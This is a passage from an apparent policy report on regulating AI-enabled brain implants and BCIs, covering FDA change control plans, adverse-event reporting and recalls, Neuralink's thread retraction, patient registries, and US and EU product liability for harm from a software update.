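The FDA might not agree to put the higher ceiling in a plan. The change is specific and does not alter the device's purpose, but laboratory tests cannot show how well patients will tolerate 4.0 milliamps, so the agency could reasonably want results from patients first. Retraining the detector is a better candidate because the company can test the retrained version on recordings from people who were not in the training data.

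The company could also make the update safer by leaving each patient's own limit at 3.5 milliamps until a clinician raises it. The update would then let clinicians set a higher limit without automatically raising it for anyone.

In the EU, the notified body would probably have to approve both changes, since either could affect safety. The detector has learned from data, so the AI Act's rule on substantial modifications could also apply from August 2028. Approval in the EU or the US would not settle who pays if the update injures someone.

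### Whether any brain implant has a plan

As of early December 2026, no approved brain implant appears to have a publicly disclosed change control plan. If one existed, it should be possible to find, because the FDA's approval letter is supposed to give the plan's title and version number. The public summary should also describe the planned changes and tests, though a company can keep trade secrets out of it.

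*Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* counted 1,614 US authorisations of AI-enabled devices up to June 2026. Only 21 went through premarket approval (PMA), the route that most permanent brain implants need.

One possible candidate is ECoG Assistant, NeuroPace's first AI feature for the RNS System. NeuroPace (2026) announced its FDA approval on 29 May. According to PharmaShots' *NeuroPace Receives the US FDA Approval for ECoG Assistant*, the company developed the tool with 124,450 brain recordings labelled by epilepsy specialists, and it picks out recordings that a clinician should review. A bad update could lead a neurologist to overlook a seizure, but the tool does not control stimulation, so it is easier to test on stored data than software that decides when to deliver a pulse.

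Companies have used plans for software changes in other devices. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease. The new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original, on data from patients who were not in the training set. It also had to do no worse than the previous version in patient subgroups. This is good evidence that a plan can work for diagnostic software that stays fixed between updates, but an implant that acts on the brain all day is harder to test this way.

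### New computers for Paradromics' implant

Paradromics' study participants have permission to use their own laptops, tablets and phones, which is an existing example of change without repeated approval. Paradromics (2026) said in its announcement of 26 August that before participants can do this, it must complete a deployment and testing process agreed with the FDA.

The devices connect through Convey, the company's user software. Separate decoding software works out what the person intends, and Convey turns the result into messages or commands for the computer. The permission allows more kinds of computers to receive the output. Paradromics did not announce similar permission to replace the decoder.

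The reasoning here is similar to that of a change control plan, but this is not legally one, because the FDA can approve those only as part of permission to sell a device, and Paradromics' implant is still in a feasibility study. One of the FDA's examples of an acceptable plan lets a company extend its skin-lesion software to new smartphones if their cameras meet a minimum specification and the software performs as well as before.

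The arrangement seems sensible for this kind of change, because approving every phone separately would take a lot of effort and reveal little about the implant. But the announcement gives no details of the tests, so it is unclear whether the company must repeat them after each major update to a phone's operating system.

### Whether approval can keep up with learning systems

The argument against one-time approval is that once the software has changed enough, the original trial may provide little evidence about the version patients are using. The FDA decides that a device is safe and effective based on evidence about a particular version. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* notes that an algorithm that keeps learning could diverge from the version the agency reviewed.

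Requiring review of every change would create the opposite problem by delaying updates that some patients need quickly. By December 2024, the numbered supplements to the RNS System's approval had reached 96, or almost nine a year since 2013, according to Beudamed's *P100026 S096*, a copy of an FDA record. These include manufacturing changes as well as design changes. Beudamed's *P100026 S090* shows that one change to the system's design or specifications took 90 days to approve in 2022. That wait would be workable for a stimulator updated once a year, but not for a speech decoder that needs retraining within a week.

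Supporters of change control plans reply that regulators can review a change in advance if the company sets clear limits on it. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a society of surgeons, argues that these plans preserve safety oversight without delaying useful improvements. Regulators in the United States, Canada and Britain published joint principles for such plans in 2023, which require companies to define the changes clearly and in a form that can be verified.

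This reply is most convincing for stimulators, because a regulator can limit what the software does as well as require it to be accurate. If separate software or hardware caps the current, a retrained detector cannot exceed that cap, whatever errors it makes. The wrong current within the permitted range can still make a patient worse, but the cap makes the worst outcome much easier to predict.

Speech BCIs have no equivalent ceiling, because a decoder must be able to produce any word the user might want. A regulator can limit only its error rate, which is difficult to test in advance for a decoder trained on one person. The FDA prefers test data from several sites, but only the user's own data can show how well the decoder works for them.

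Stored recordings also show only how the user's brain behaved with the old decoder, and the user may respond differently to the new one. Khajehnejad and colleagues report that changing the feedback a person receives can change their neural activity. A new decoder could therefore perform worse in conversation than it did on the recordings.

For these decoders, it would make more sense for the regulator to approve the recalibration procedure than each result. The procedure could include a short live test with a minimum score after every retraining, and a button that lets the user return to the previous version. The regulator could then review changes within set limits, but some of the evidence would come from each user at home. A change to the decoder's design or to its language model should still get a separate review, because it could affect every user at once.

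### What clinicians, patients and developers need explained

A clinician who doesn't understand what a stimulator's software is doing will find it hard to tell whether an update has made it worse. Schopp, D’Imperio and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Meaningful Explainability for NeuroAI*, argue that different people need different explanations:

| Group | What they mainly want to know |
|---|---|
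| Clinicians | Which signals led to a recommendation, whether it is clinically plausible, and what it is likely to do for the patient |
| Patients | Enough about the reasons for a decision to give informed consent and keep control of their treatment |
| Developers | How the model works internally, so that they can examine it and find faults |
| Regulators | Documentation that lets them trace and check what the model does |

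The article is a viewpoint that draws on other studies. Its evidence on clinicians comes largely from expert interviews, which are useful for learning why people want an explanation but poor for measuring how many do. The claims about patients and developers come from the wider literature on medical AI, so some may not hold for people with brain implants.

The interviews suggest that most clinicians do not want a full account of the algorithm. They would rather see how a brain signal relates to changes in symptoms, or how a new setting might affect the patient. Too much technical detail could get in the way during a short appointment.

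Few researchers provide even this. Schopp and colleagues cite a review in which only about 9% of studies of AI-enabled neurotechnology in neurology and psychiatry used any method of explanation. The most common specific method was SHAP, which divides a model's output among its inputs:

output = average output + contribution of input 1 + contribution of input 2 + …

For example, a SHAP analysis might show that high beta power accounted for most of a recommendation to raise the current, but not whether the beta reading was accurate. In the patient whose current rose during walks, SHAP would have correctly attributed the increase to the beta reading without revealing that movement had corrupted it. A clinician would also need to see the raw signal and know what the patient was doing at the time.

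Schopp and colleagues propose a dashboard that would show much of this together: time-stamped brain signals, the patient's activity, current settings, expected benefits and possible side effects. They designed it around Medtronic's Summit RC+S, a research stimulator that Lampert and colleagues list as discontinued, and illustrated it with dummy data. The next step would be to test whether it helps clinicians catch mistakes.

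The dashboard would be especially useful after an update if it showed the old and new versions side by side. The FDA already recommends that the labelling for a device with a change control plan describe the changes, the data supporting them and the device's current performance. A neurologist would also want to know whether the new version would have treated a patient differently the previous week. The company could find out by running both versions on the patient's stored recordings.

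Schopp and colleagues also suggest using clinicians' feedback on the dashboard to train the model further. This could make the model more accurate, but retraining on these corrections would create a new version, and the company would need either an approved plan or a new application before releasing it to patients.

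## Whether regulators learn of failures in implants already in use

Once an update reaches patients, the FDA relies mainly on companies, hospitals, doctors and patients to report any harm or other problems, rather than monitoring the implants itself. It can also order studies.

### How a failure should reach the FDA

A manufacturer has 30 days to tell the FDA that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to either if it happened again. The deadline is five working days if the company has to act quickly to prevent serious harm. Hospitals must report suspected deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer.

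Doctors and patients can report too, but Saver and Saver point out that the law does not require them to. A neurologist in private practice may be the first to hear of a problem yet have no legal duty to report it. The FDA publishes reports from all these sources in a database called MAUDE.

| Route | What starts it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory report | A company or hospital suspects that a device caused serious harm, or a company learns of a dangerous malfunction | Somebody has to suspect the device |
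| Voluntary report | A doctor, patient or relative decides to write in | Many never do |
| Post-approval study | The FDA makes the study a condition of premarket approval | Results can take years |
| Ordered surveillance | The FDA orders a study of a class II or III device, for example because it will stay in the body for more than a year | The FDA has to choose to order it |
| Recall | Usually the company decides, though the FDA can order one | It often relies on the reports above |

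A recall may only require the company to correct the implant's software or send doctors a warning, so a surgeon does not always have to remove the device. The FDA puts recalls into three classes, and class I is for faults with a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death.

The reporting system can work with very few reports. According to Fierce Biotech's *Medtronic issues EU safety warning for Percept PC deep brain stimulation implant*, four of these implants stopped working after patients had cardioversion, an electric shock that corrects the heart's rhythm. Medtronic warned European doctors that other patients might need their implants replaced. In an October 2021 notice, Medtronic described a fix to the implant's software, which the clinic's updated tablet would install when it next connected to the implant. It helped that each implant had stopped working soon after a shock,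 which made the failures easy to recognise.

### How a software fault could go unnoticed

Medtronic found two faults in the tablet software for the same implant in early 2021. One was obvious, and Medtronic (2021) told clinicians that it could make the tablet crash repeatedly, leaving them about a minute at a time to program the implant.

The other fault was much harder to see because checking the settings would not have revealed it. Some patients have "cycling" stimulation, which switches on and off at set intervals. When a clinician copied these settings from an old implant to a new one, cycling stayed off, but the tablet's screen and reports showed it as on. Medtronic (2021) explained in its notice that the patient then received stimulation all the time.

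This was an ordinary programming error, and Medtronic could describe exactly when it occurred. A fault in a learned model might be less regular. Suppose an update makes an adaptive stimulator slightly too quick to raise its current, and a man with Parkinson's disease becomes irritable and impulsive over the next month. His wife tells the neurologist, who knows that both Parkinson's and its drugs can cause such changes and lowers a drug dose. Nobody suspects the implant, so nobody has a duty to report the case, and the manufacturer never hears about it.

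Bennett, MacGuire and colleagues (2021) also thought that psychiatric problems in people with Parkinson's probably came from the disease rather than DBS. In *Characterizing Complications of Deep Brain Stimulation Devices*, they analysed ten years of MAUDE reports on one category of DBS device and found no reports of depression or suicide, although both occur in these patients. Their view may usually be right, but the reports cannot support it, because a doctor who blames the disease has no reason to file a report.

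Stimulation can affect mood. In studies of DBS for obsessive-compulsive disorder, temporary hypomania (an abnormally elevated or irritable mood) was the most common side effect of stimulation, according to the review *Predictors of deep brain stimulation response in patients with obsessive compulsive disorder*. Six of the studies reported suicidal thoughts, suicide attempts or suicides. These patients were severely ill before surgery, and in most cases the available data did not show whether DBS had contributed.

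Worse symptoms are just as ambiguous. Bryson's *Top Patient Complaint About DBS Device* describes another ten-year analysis of MAUDE, in which the main complaint from people with Parkinson's was ineffective stimulation. The cause could be a broken lead, a poor setting, a software fault or disease progression. To tell these apart, an investigator would need to know which software was running and what current it delivered when the symptoms began.

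### What adverse-event reports show

The FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* database lists 2,427 reports for its main category of DBS device in 2021, 4,388 in 2024 and 3,428 in 2025. The total, including the other years up to mid-2026, is 17,617.

These figures do not show that DBS became more dangerous and then safer, because more people may have had implants in 2024, or companies may have reported more minor problems. Over half of the reports (10,089) recorded no patient symptoms. Connection faults, high electrical resistance and battery problems were among the most common device problems.

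The MAUDE database lists 221 reports of cognitive changes and 86 of confusion or disorientation, but no category for depression, mania or suicidal thoughts. The list stops at problems with 48 reports, so it may omit a few such cases. Even so, the contrast with the psychiatric trials suggests that MAUDE is a poor source for detecting changes in mood.

Researchers can also easily search the wrong part of the database. Bennett and colleagues found only 221 separate complications in ten years of reports because they searched a category for Parkinson's symptoms other than tremor, which contained mostly Boston Scientific devices. Medtronic's and Abbott's devices were in the much larger tremor category. The FDA counts epilepsy stimulators in another category, which had 36 reports in 2021 and 83 in 2025.

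Recalls have the same problem. The main DBS category lists 14 recalls since 2021, all class II. But Brusco (2023) reports a class I recall in July 2023 of Abbott implants, including its Infinity stimulators for DBS. Patients use a phone app to put the implant in a mode that turns off stimulation before an MRI scan, and some implants could not leave this mode afterwards. The recall also covered spinal cord stimulators, so the FDA may have filed it under a category for those devices. Someone who checked only the main DBS category would have missed this recall, which was more serious than any listed there.

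Dalrymple, Jones and colleagues (2025) say in *Overcoming failure* that the line between serious and other adverse events is often blurry, and that hospitals and published studies apply it inconsistently.

Some software also draws very few reports. *Postmarket Safety Surveillance of FDA-Cleared Prescription Digital Therapeutics*, a study of treatments that consist only of software, found two relevant MAUDE reports up to April 2025. These products may be very safe, or patients may not think of a disappointing app as a medical device that has failed.

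### Are recalls too few and too slow?

The most quoted evidence that regulators neglect brain implants comes from McDonald, Lau and colleagues' *Regulatory oversights for implantable neurodevices* (2019). They searched an international database of more than 70,000 safety alerts and recalls from 2008 to 2017 and found that only 229 concerned neural implants. Saver and Saver call this disproportionately low, even allowing for the small number of neural implants.

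But 229 out of 70,000 is about 0.3%, which is hard to interpret unless we know what share of all devices in use were neural implants. If the share was 0.1%, neural implants had about three times as many notices as expected. If it was 1%, they had about a third as many. Even if we knew the share, a low rate could mean that the implants were reliable or that nobody noticed their faults.

The notices also differ widely in size, though each counts as one recall. Fierce Biotech describes one Percept recall that covered 12 implants, and another for tablet software that users had downloaded more than 5,300 times.

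McDonald and colleagues also estimated that an average of fifteen years passed between a neural implant's first approval and the start of its recall. The fault may not have existed for most of that time, so the figure can make the response look slower than it was. For example, the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Medtronic Neuromodulation* (2026) lists a recall of DBS adaptor kits that began in May 2026. The kits come under an approval from 1997, so by this measure the recall took almost 29 years, even if the factory made the faulty batch the year before. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Clinician Programmer Application (CPA)* (2021) lists a recall of programming software under the same approval.

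A better measure would track the time from the first patient affected to the first report, and from that report to the recall. This would also show who was slow. A company that did nothing about complaints for two years needs a different remedy from one that acted within a week of a doctor finally linking the problem to the implant.

### Whether companies finish their follow-up studies

Because reports are so incomplete, regulators depend heavily on studies that follow a defined group of patients. Rathi, Krumholz and colleagues (2020), in *Postmarket Clinical Evidence for High-Risk Therapeutic Medical Devices*, tracked 204 studies of 28 devices that the FDA had approved in 2010 and 2011. Eight to ten years after approval, researchers had completed and reported final results for only 75 of the studies (37%).

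This record is poor, but not mainly because companies defied the FDA. The agency had required only 33 of the studies, and 25 of those were complete. Manufacturers and independent researchers had done the other studies voluntarily. More than half of the devices were for heart and circulatory conditions, so the results may not hold for brain implants.

The studies that finished were often useful. Of 22 designed to show that a device was better than an alternative, 12 did not. Investigators stopped another study, of a device for brain aneurysms, because so many patients died or became dependent on others.

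For implants that use machine learning, the delay in getting results is a bigger problem than the completion rate. The median time from the start of a study to its final results was 5.1 years. A company that updated its software once a year would be on its fifth or sixth version by then, and the results might combine data from all of those versions.

### Why BCI safety records cannot yet be compared

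No BCI has FDA approval for long-term use, and China approved NEO only in March 2026, so most evidence about BCI safety comes from trials. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Xing, Zhang and Tu, 2026) reviewed this evidence in October and concluded that it cannot show which type of implant is safest.

Even the number of people studied is uncertain. One review counted 67 participants in long-term trials from 1998 to 2023, while another with broader criteria counted 214 patients. The same person often appears in several papers, so adding up the participants in each paper overstates the total.

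Three of the best safety records show why comparison is so difficult. The last column divides the events by the time under observation, which Xing and colleagues do not do:

| Study | People | Time observed | Events counted | Events per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrainGate, with electrodes in the cortex and a connector through the skin | 14 | 12,203 participant-days | 68 related to the device | 2.0 |
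| SWITCH, with Synchron's Stentrode in a vein | 4 | 12 months each | 8 mild effects of the device | 2.0 |
| Electrical stimulation of the cortex to produce touch sensations | 5 | 27 implant-years | 53 sensations that outlasted the stimulation | 2.0 |

The almost identical rates do not show that the implants are equally safe, because the studies counted different kinds of events. About half of BrainGate's events were irritation and other skin changes around the incision or connector, and six of the 68 were serious. SWITCH's events were bruises, anaemia, a haematoma and tiredness, and all resolved without treatment. The third study counted sensations that mostly lasted less than ten seconds. Following four people for a year also cannot reveal rare or late harms.

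A reporting system that counts injuries and broken parts could miss failures that involve neither. One woman in Utrecht used a BCI at home for almost seven years, and for more than three of them it was her only way to start a conversation. Her control of it then became unreliable and she stopped using it, although researchers found no technical malfunction.

Xing and colleagues propose that every trial collect the same basic information:

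| Part of the record | What it would contain |
|---|---|
| Person before surgery | Disease and its course, abilities, medication, support at home, and a tested alternative if the implant fails |
| Operation and equipment | Parts and software versions, position of the implant, and any departure from the plan |
| Exposure | Days implanted, hours of use, time on each software version, and any stimulation delivered |
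| Repeated checks | Symptoms, wound, scans, signal quality, reliance on the device, and burden on caregivers |
| Each adverse event | Severity, likely cause, how and when someone detected it, treatment, response time and outcome |
| Final status | Whether the implant is in use, repaired, removed, left inactive or abandoned, or whether researchers lost contact |

Extra questions would cover risks specific to one design, such as clotting around an implant in a vein. If a signal changed but the patient had no symptoms, the team would first repeat the measurement under the same conditions and check the software and connections. It would call in a clinician if the change persisted.

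The most valuable item for machine learning in Xing and colleagues' dataset is the time spent on each software version. Without it, an injury that follows an update might count against the old software, and results that look stable for years might come from several quite different decoders. They acknowledge that nobody has tested the dataset across several hospitals, and they warn that filling in a form does not itself make patients safer.

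### Neuralink's retracted threads

Neuralink's first participant, Noland Arbaugh, received his implant in January 2024. In the weeks after surgery, some of the threads carrying its electrodes pulled out of his brain, and his control of the cursor got worse. On 20 March the company livestreamed him playing chess with the implant but did not mention the threads.

Neuralink disclosed the problem on its website on 8 May, the same day the Wall Street Journal reported it. The company wrote that "a number of threads" had retracted but did not say how many. Later that month the Journal, citing Arbaugh, reported that only about 15% of the threads were still in place. It also reported that the FDA had agreed to a second implantation after Neuralink proposed placing the threads deeper.

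Reuters reported on 15 May that Neuralink had known from animal tests that threads might retract. One of its sources said the FDA had seen those results before allowing the trial. The FDA may therefore have known of the risk before the operation, but the public learned of the problem more than three months after it. The date Neuralink told the FDA about Arbaugh's threads is not public.

The ordinary reporting rules do not cover a device in a trial like this one. A sponsor that learns of an unanticipated serious problem has ten working days to evaluate it and report to the FDA and the ethics boards. Retraction may not have counted as such a problem if the trial plan already listed it as a risk and it did not endanger Arbaugh's health. The sponsor does not have to tell the public, and the FDA generally keeps trial files confidential.

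There is therefore no good evidence that Neuralink broke a reporting rule. The stronger criticism is that it showed people a successful demonstration without mentioning a fault that mattered to anyone thinking of volunteering.

Software also made the fault harder to detect from outside. Neuralink changed its algorithm to make better use of the remaining electrodes, and reported that Arbaugh's cursor control then exceeded its earlier level. A regulator who looked only at cursor speed would have seen an improvement, even though the implant had lost most of its connections.

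### Would a registry help?

Saver and Saver propose a mandatory, searchable public registry with all adverse-event reports and recalls for each neural implant, an idea they take from McDonald and colleagues. They also want to require doctors to report unexpected harm.

Putting the records in one place would make a recall like Abbott's easier to find. But the FDA already publishes most of this information, and a better collection of reports would still not show how many people had the implant without trouble. Requiring doctors to report problems would help only when they suspect the device rather than the disease.

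A registry would be much more useful if it enrolled everyone at the time of surgery and followed them whether or not anything went wrong. Suppose 10% of DBS patients normally become depressed in a given year, and a software update raises this to 13%. A neurologist with 30 patients would expect about four cases instead of three, which nobody would notice. Among 5,000 patients in a registry, there would be about 650 cases instead of 500, a difference far too large to attribute to chance. Regulators could find the pattern in the registry even if every doctor had blamed Parkinson's for the depression.

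This would work only if the registry recorded mood and software versions, which a database can easily be designed without. *Short-term 30-day adverse events following awake versus asleep deep brain stimulation* uses a US surgical database to compare complications in 1,778 patients. Thirty days is long enough to catch many infections and bleeds, but not harm from a software update three years later. A registry of DBS for dystonia, described in *Real-world outcomes of Deep Brain Stimulation for dystonia treatment*, follows patients for up to three years. It does not count the underlying disease as an adverse event unless it becomes more severe or frequent. This rule sensibly avoids pointless entries, but it again relies on a clinician to notice the change.

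The main objection to a registry is the work it would create for clinics, which would have to collect data for decades when many already struggle to find time for programming visits. Hospitals and insurers also do not use the FDA's unique device identifiers in their own records, so staff might have to enter much of the data by hand. Xing and colleagues would introduce a registry only after studies had produced enough evidence to recommend when to stop using, repair or remove an implant, and had shown that hospitals could collect the data reliably.

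The simplest parts need not wait that long. Xing and colleagues think researchers could already standardise how they record equipment, software versions and the final status of each implant. Manufacturers hold much of this information and could supply it automatically. A registry limited to these fields and a short yearly questionnaire on mood and function would cost far less than the full dataset, and would provide the denominator that MAUDE lacks.

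But it should not publish individual records. Saver and Saver estimate that fewer than 200 people have permanent BCIs for motor control, so a hospital's name and the month of an operation could be enough to identify someone. The public could see totals for each device and software version, while regulators and approved researchers could see the individual records.

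## Who pays when an implant causes harm

A registry could show that an update had made patients impulsive, but it would not compensate them. The invented patient with Parkinson's disease has an adaptive stimulator that becomes slightly too quick to raise its current after an update. Over the next ten weeks he loses $150,000 on online betting, which had never interested him. His wife phones the clinic in the second and fourth weeks. The neurologist lowers a drug dose but does not adjust the stimulator, and the betting stops only when a colleague returns the implant to continuous stimulation.

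Suppose the FDA gave the stimulator premarket approval (PMA) and approved the update. A separate software firm wrote the detector that decides when the patient is moving too slowly. The neurologist, who works for the hospital, had asked the manufacturer's representative about the update, and the representative said no settings needed checking. The patient therefore has five possible defendants. Law360 expects similar disputes over BCIs, because a hardware defect, a software bug and a surgical error could each be the fault of a different company or person.

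A court can treat gambling losses as the result of an injury. In 2008 a US jury awarded about $8 million to a man who had become a compulsive gambler while taking pramipexole, a drug for Parkinson's. FDA approval does not usually protect the maker of a brand-name drug from a claim that its warnings were inadequate, but it often protects the maker of an implant.

### Why the manufacturer may not have to pay

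Most American injury claims rest on state law, which federal law can override under a doctrine called preemption. The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 bar states from imposing any safety or effectiveness requirement "different from, or in addition to" the federal requirements for a device.

In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a case about a balloon catheter that burst during a heart procedure, the Supreme Court held that this rule blocks many injury claims as well as state regulations. Judge McHugh (2019), in *Walls v. Medtronic, Inc.*, explains the test that courts now apply:

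1. Has the federal government set requirements for this particular device?
2. Would the patient's claim impose a safety or effectiveness requirement that differs from those requirements or adds to them?

For a PMA device, the answer to the first question is always yes, because the company must make the device almost exactly as the FDA approved it. The answer to the second is usually yes for claims about design or warnings, because a verdict for the patient would mean the company should have sold a different device or written a different label.

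The Court had reached the opposite result in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), which concerned a pacemaker cleared through the 510(k) route. A finding of equivalence does not impose the same kind of device-specific safety requirements.

A patient with a PMA device can still bring a "parallel" claim, in which the state duty matches a federal one. For example, a company that breaks FDA manufacturing rules may also be negligent under state law. But in *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), the Supreme Court held that patients cannot sue a company for deceiving the FDA. So the patient must find conduct that broke a federal rule and would also have been wrongful under ordinary state law.

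Identifying a specific violation is hard at the start of a case, when the patient may not have seen any test results. A company usually asks the court to dismiss the claims before it has to hand over internal documents. Edward Walls and his wife sued over two Medtronic brain stimulators and a lead, and Judge McHugh dismissed their case partly because they had not identified a violation, but left them free to try again.

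If the FDA approved the hypothetical update through a PMA supplement, the manufacturer would probably have the same protection as for the original device. Its protection would be less certain if it released the update under a change control plan. If the detector had failed one of the plan's tests, the patient would have a promising parallel claim. If the detector had passed every test, the company would argue that the plan was a federal requirement, and the patient would reply that the FDA had never reviewed that version. No court appears to have decided this point.

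### How the approval route affects a claim

| Route | Usual effect on injury claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| PMA | Preemption blocks most claims about design and warnings | NeuroPace's RNS System |
| 510(k) clearance | Most claims can go ahead | Precision Neuroscience's Layer 7 |
| De novo, for a new kind of device with low or moderate risk | Unsettled | Dexcom's G6 glucose monitor |
| Investigational device exemption | Many courts block claims about the design that the FDA allowed | Neuralink's implant |

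*New case law and liability risks for manufacturers of medical AI* (Gerke and Simon, 2025) addresses what recent court decisions mean for these manufacturers. The de novo route matters because a new AI product often has no close predecessor. In July 2024 a federal court in Louisiana held that preemption blocks claims about the safety and effectiveness of a de novo device, according to Tauber (2024), a lawyer who writes for a blog on defending drug and device companies. The patient, Katelyn Dickson, had sued over a monitor meant to alert its user to dangerous blood sugar levels.

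According to Tauber, the court left Dickson free to try again with a failure-to-warn claim if she alleged facts showing that Dexcom could have revised its warnings on its own. Other courts need not follow this trial court's decision. The ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana in *Dickson v. Dexcom Inc.* records that Dexcom first asked for the dispute to go to private arbitration. An implant company whose patients accept terms in a phone app might try the same.

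Oddly, a patient with temporary electrodes on the surface of the brain may find it easier to sue than a patient with a permanent stimulator, even though the stimulator poses more risk. The Supreme Court defended this outcome in *Riegel* by pointing out that a jury sees the patient a device injured but not the patients it helped, while the FDA considers both.

That defence depends on how much the FDA knew. The main trial of adaptive stimulation, for example, was too small to rule out an uncommon change in mood. Tschider, a law professor, argues that if the FDA cannot reasonably reduce the risks of AI-enabled devices, injured patients should be able to recover through product liability claims. This seems right for harms that the approval trial was too small to detect, but less convincing for a side effect that the FDA knew about and judged acceptable.

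### Court decisions on stimulators

Medtronic has won at least five cases over its brain stimulators since 2004. In the earliest, *Davenport v. Medtronic, Inc.* (Kelly, 2004), the court ruled against a man with Parkinson's who had claimed negligence, breach of warranty and strict liability. In 2015 a federal judge in New Jersey dismissed the claims of an elderly Parkinson's patient who said he had needed several operations to replace a faulty device (Burchyns, 2015, *Medtronic Ducks Liability Claims Over Brain Stimulators*). McHugh counts twelve state-law claims in that case, all of which failed.

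A federal court in Maryland dismissed the most recent case, *Merkle v. Medtronic*, in May 2026. According to Mealey's *Maryland Federal Judge Finds Claims In Defective Medical Device Case Are Preempted* (2026), Katie Merkle had not shown that Medtronic's statements to private parties violated FDA requirements or state law.

Six days later the same court, the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland, ruled the other way in a case about a spinal cord stimulator. In *DiToto v. Nevro Corporation* (2026), it let most of Perry DiToto's case against the manufacturer continue. DiToto had chronic back pain and met Nevro sales representatives before receiving his implant. Jenner Law's *When can you sue maker of approved medical device*, which takes the patient's side, reports that eight of his nine claims survived. They included claims that Nevro under-reported injuries to the FDA, failed to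 provide proper training and made promises through its representatives.

Reed Smith, a law firm that defends manufacturers, objects in *DiToto is a total mess* that the judge began with a presumption against preemption. This is a good objection, because the Supreme Court abandoned that presumption in 2016 for laws with an express preemption clause. The firm also argues that a device's failure does not show that the company broke an FDA rule. But even Reed Smith accepts that the warranty claim was plausible, because some courts allow claims over voluntary promises that go beyond what the FDA approved.

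*Wildman v. Medtronic, Incorporated* illustrates this kind of claim. A patient complained that an implant for back pain had not lasted as long as the company promised. The appeals court let the claim proceed because the promise could go further than anything the FDA had reviewed. The invented patient could make a similar argument if a manufacturer advertised that its adaptive stimulator "never affects your personality".

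Negligence claims sometimes survive preemption too. Reed Smith's *The narrow gap is not wide enough for Wieder* describes a suit over a child's cochlear implant that short-circuited, allegedly because fluid got in. The court found most of the claims preempted, including those about design and warnings, but allowed three negligence claims to continue.

The Supreme Court has since made preemption harder to escape. In *Monsanto v. Durnell*, decided in June 2026, it relied on *Riegel* in holding that federal pesticide law blocked a man's claim that the weedkiller Roundup should have carried a cancer warning. Iowa State University's Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation, in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*, describes the preemption clauses in the pesticide and device laws as materially identical. According to Reed Smith, the Court also noted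 that *Riegel* had not examined parallel claims, so lower courts may have to reconsider how wide the exception for parallel claims is.

More decisions on stimulators are coming. In June 2026 the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation brought together some suits over spinal cord stimulators and listed 46 related cases against Boston Scientific, Abbott, Nevro and Medtronic (*MDL 3181 Transfer Order*, 2026). These devices do not act on the brain, but most of the legal questions are the same.

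### Warnings go to the doctor

Even without preemption, the manufacturer may not have to warn the patient. Under the "learned intermediary" doctrine, which most states follow, a company that sells a prescription drug or device must warn the physician, who then advises the patient. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* (2026) gives two reasons for the rule. A doctor can apply general warnings to a particular patient, and it was once impractical for manufacturers to warn patients directly.

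The paper argues that both reasons apply poorly to generative AI, because a doctor may be less able than the developer to spot a mistake that looks plausible. Much the same is true of an implant's learned controller. The patient's wife is more likely to notice a problem than the neurologist, who cannot see why the detector raised the current. The company could easily warn the couple through the patient's phone app.

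If a manufacturer writes to the neurologist that an update might increase impulsivity, it has probably met its duty to warn, even if the patient never hears about the letter. If it warns nobody, federal preemption could still defeat the patient's claim. In *McMullen v. Medtronic* (2005), a couple sued over two Activa brain stimulators. FDA rules allowed Medtronic to add a warning after sale but did not require it to, so the federal appeals court held that state law could not require one either.

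### The other American defendants

Before holding the software supplier strictly liable, a court would have to decide that the detector is a product, since strict liability generally applies to products and not services. *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (2026) reports that in May 2025 a federal court treated an AI chatbot as a product for claims about its design. The case settled before any appeal. The patient would also have to show a design defect. According to *Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare*, this means showing that the risk was foreseeable, that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced it, and that omitting that design made the product unreasonably unsafe. A detector that waited longer before raising the current might be such an alternative.

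The supplier would probably reply that the detector is part of a PMA device and that preemption protects suppliers too. A 1998 federal law also shields many suppliers of implant parts, but it is unclear whether software counts as a part.

Preemption covers devices but not medical practice, so the patient can sue the neurologist for malpractice. The patient must show that the neurologist treated him less carefully than a reasonably competent specialist would have, and that this caused his loss. Expert witnesses usually tell the jury what competent specialists do, but few doctors have enough experience with adaptive updates for a clear custom to exist.

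Lowering a drug dose after the first call was probably reasonable, because Parkinson's drugs are a well-known cause of gambling. After the second call, a careful neurologist might have asked what else had changed. If the patient had lost $50,000 by then, the neurologist would owe him at most the $100,000 he lost afterward. In *Defining AI liability* (2025), David Simon told Medical Economics that early AI cases will probably resemble older device suits, in which patients mainly sued manufacturers. But where preemption protects the manufacturer, the patient's lawyer has a strong reason to sue the doctor instead.

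A hospital normally has to pay for the negligence of its employees. It can also be negligent itself, for example if it had no system for passing urgent calls to the neurologist. American courts seldom treat hospitals as sellers of the implants they use, so strict liability is unlikely.

**The company representative.** The representative's advice that no settings needed checking is easier to challenge than the device's design, because the FDA never approved that advice. In *Medtronic v. Malander* (2013), an Indiana appeals court allowed a claim over what Medtronic's staff told a surgeon during an operation on a heart device. The representative's employer would usually pay any damages. The patient would struggle to prove what the representative said, since these conversations often leave no record.

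All of these claims need proof that the update caused the gambling. The implant's log might be too coarse to show why the current rose. The neurologist had also changed a drug dose, so each defendant could blame the drug or the disease.

### The same case in Europe

European law gives the invented patient a better chance against the manufacturer. The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products. The patient must prove that the device was defective and that the defect caused an injury, but not that the manufacturer was negligent. European device approval does not block the claim.

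The new rules cover products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. Older implants generally stay under the 1985 directive, which also imposes strict liability but does not expressly mention software. An older implant might come under the new rules if an update changes it substantially enough that it legally counts as a new product.

Several of the changes would help this patient:

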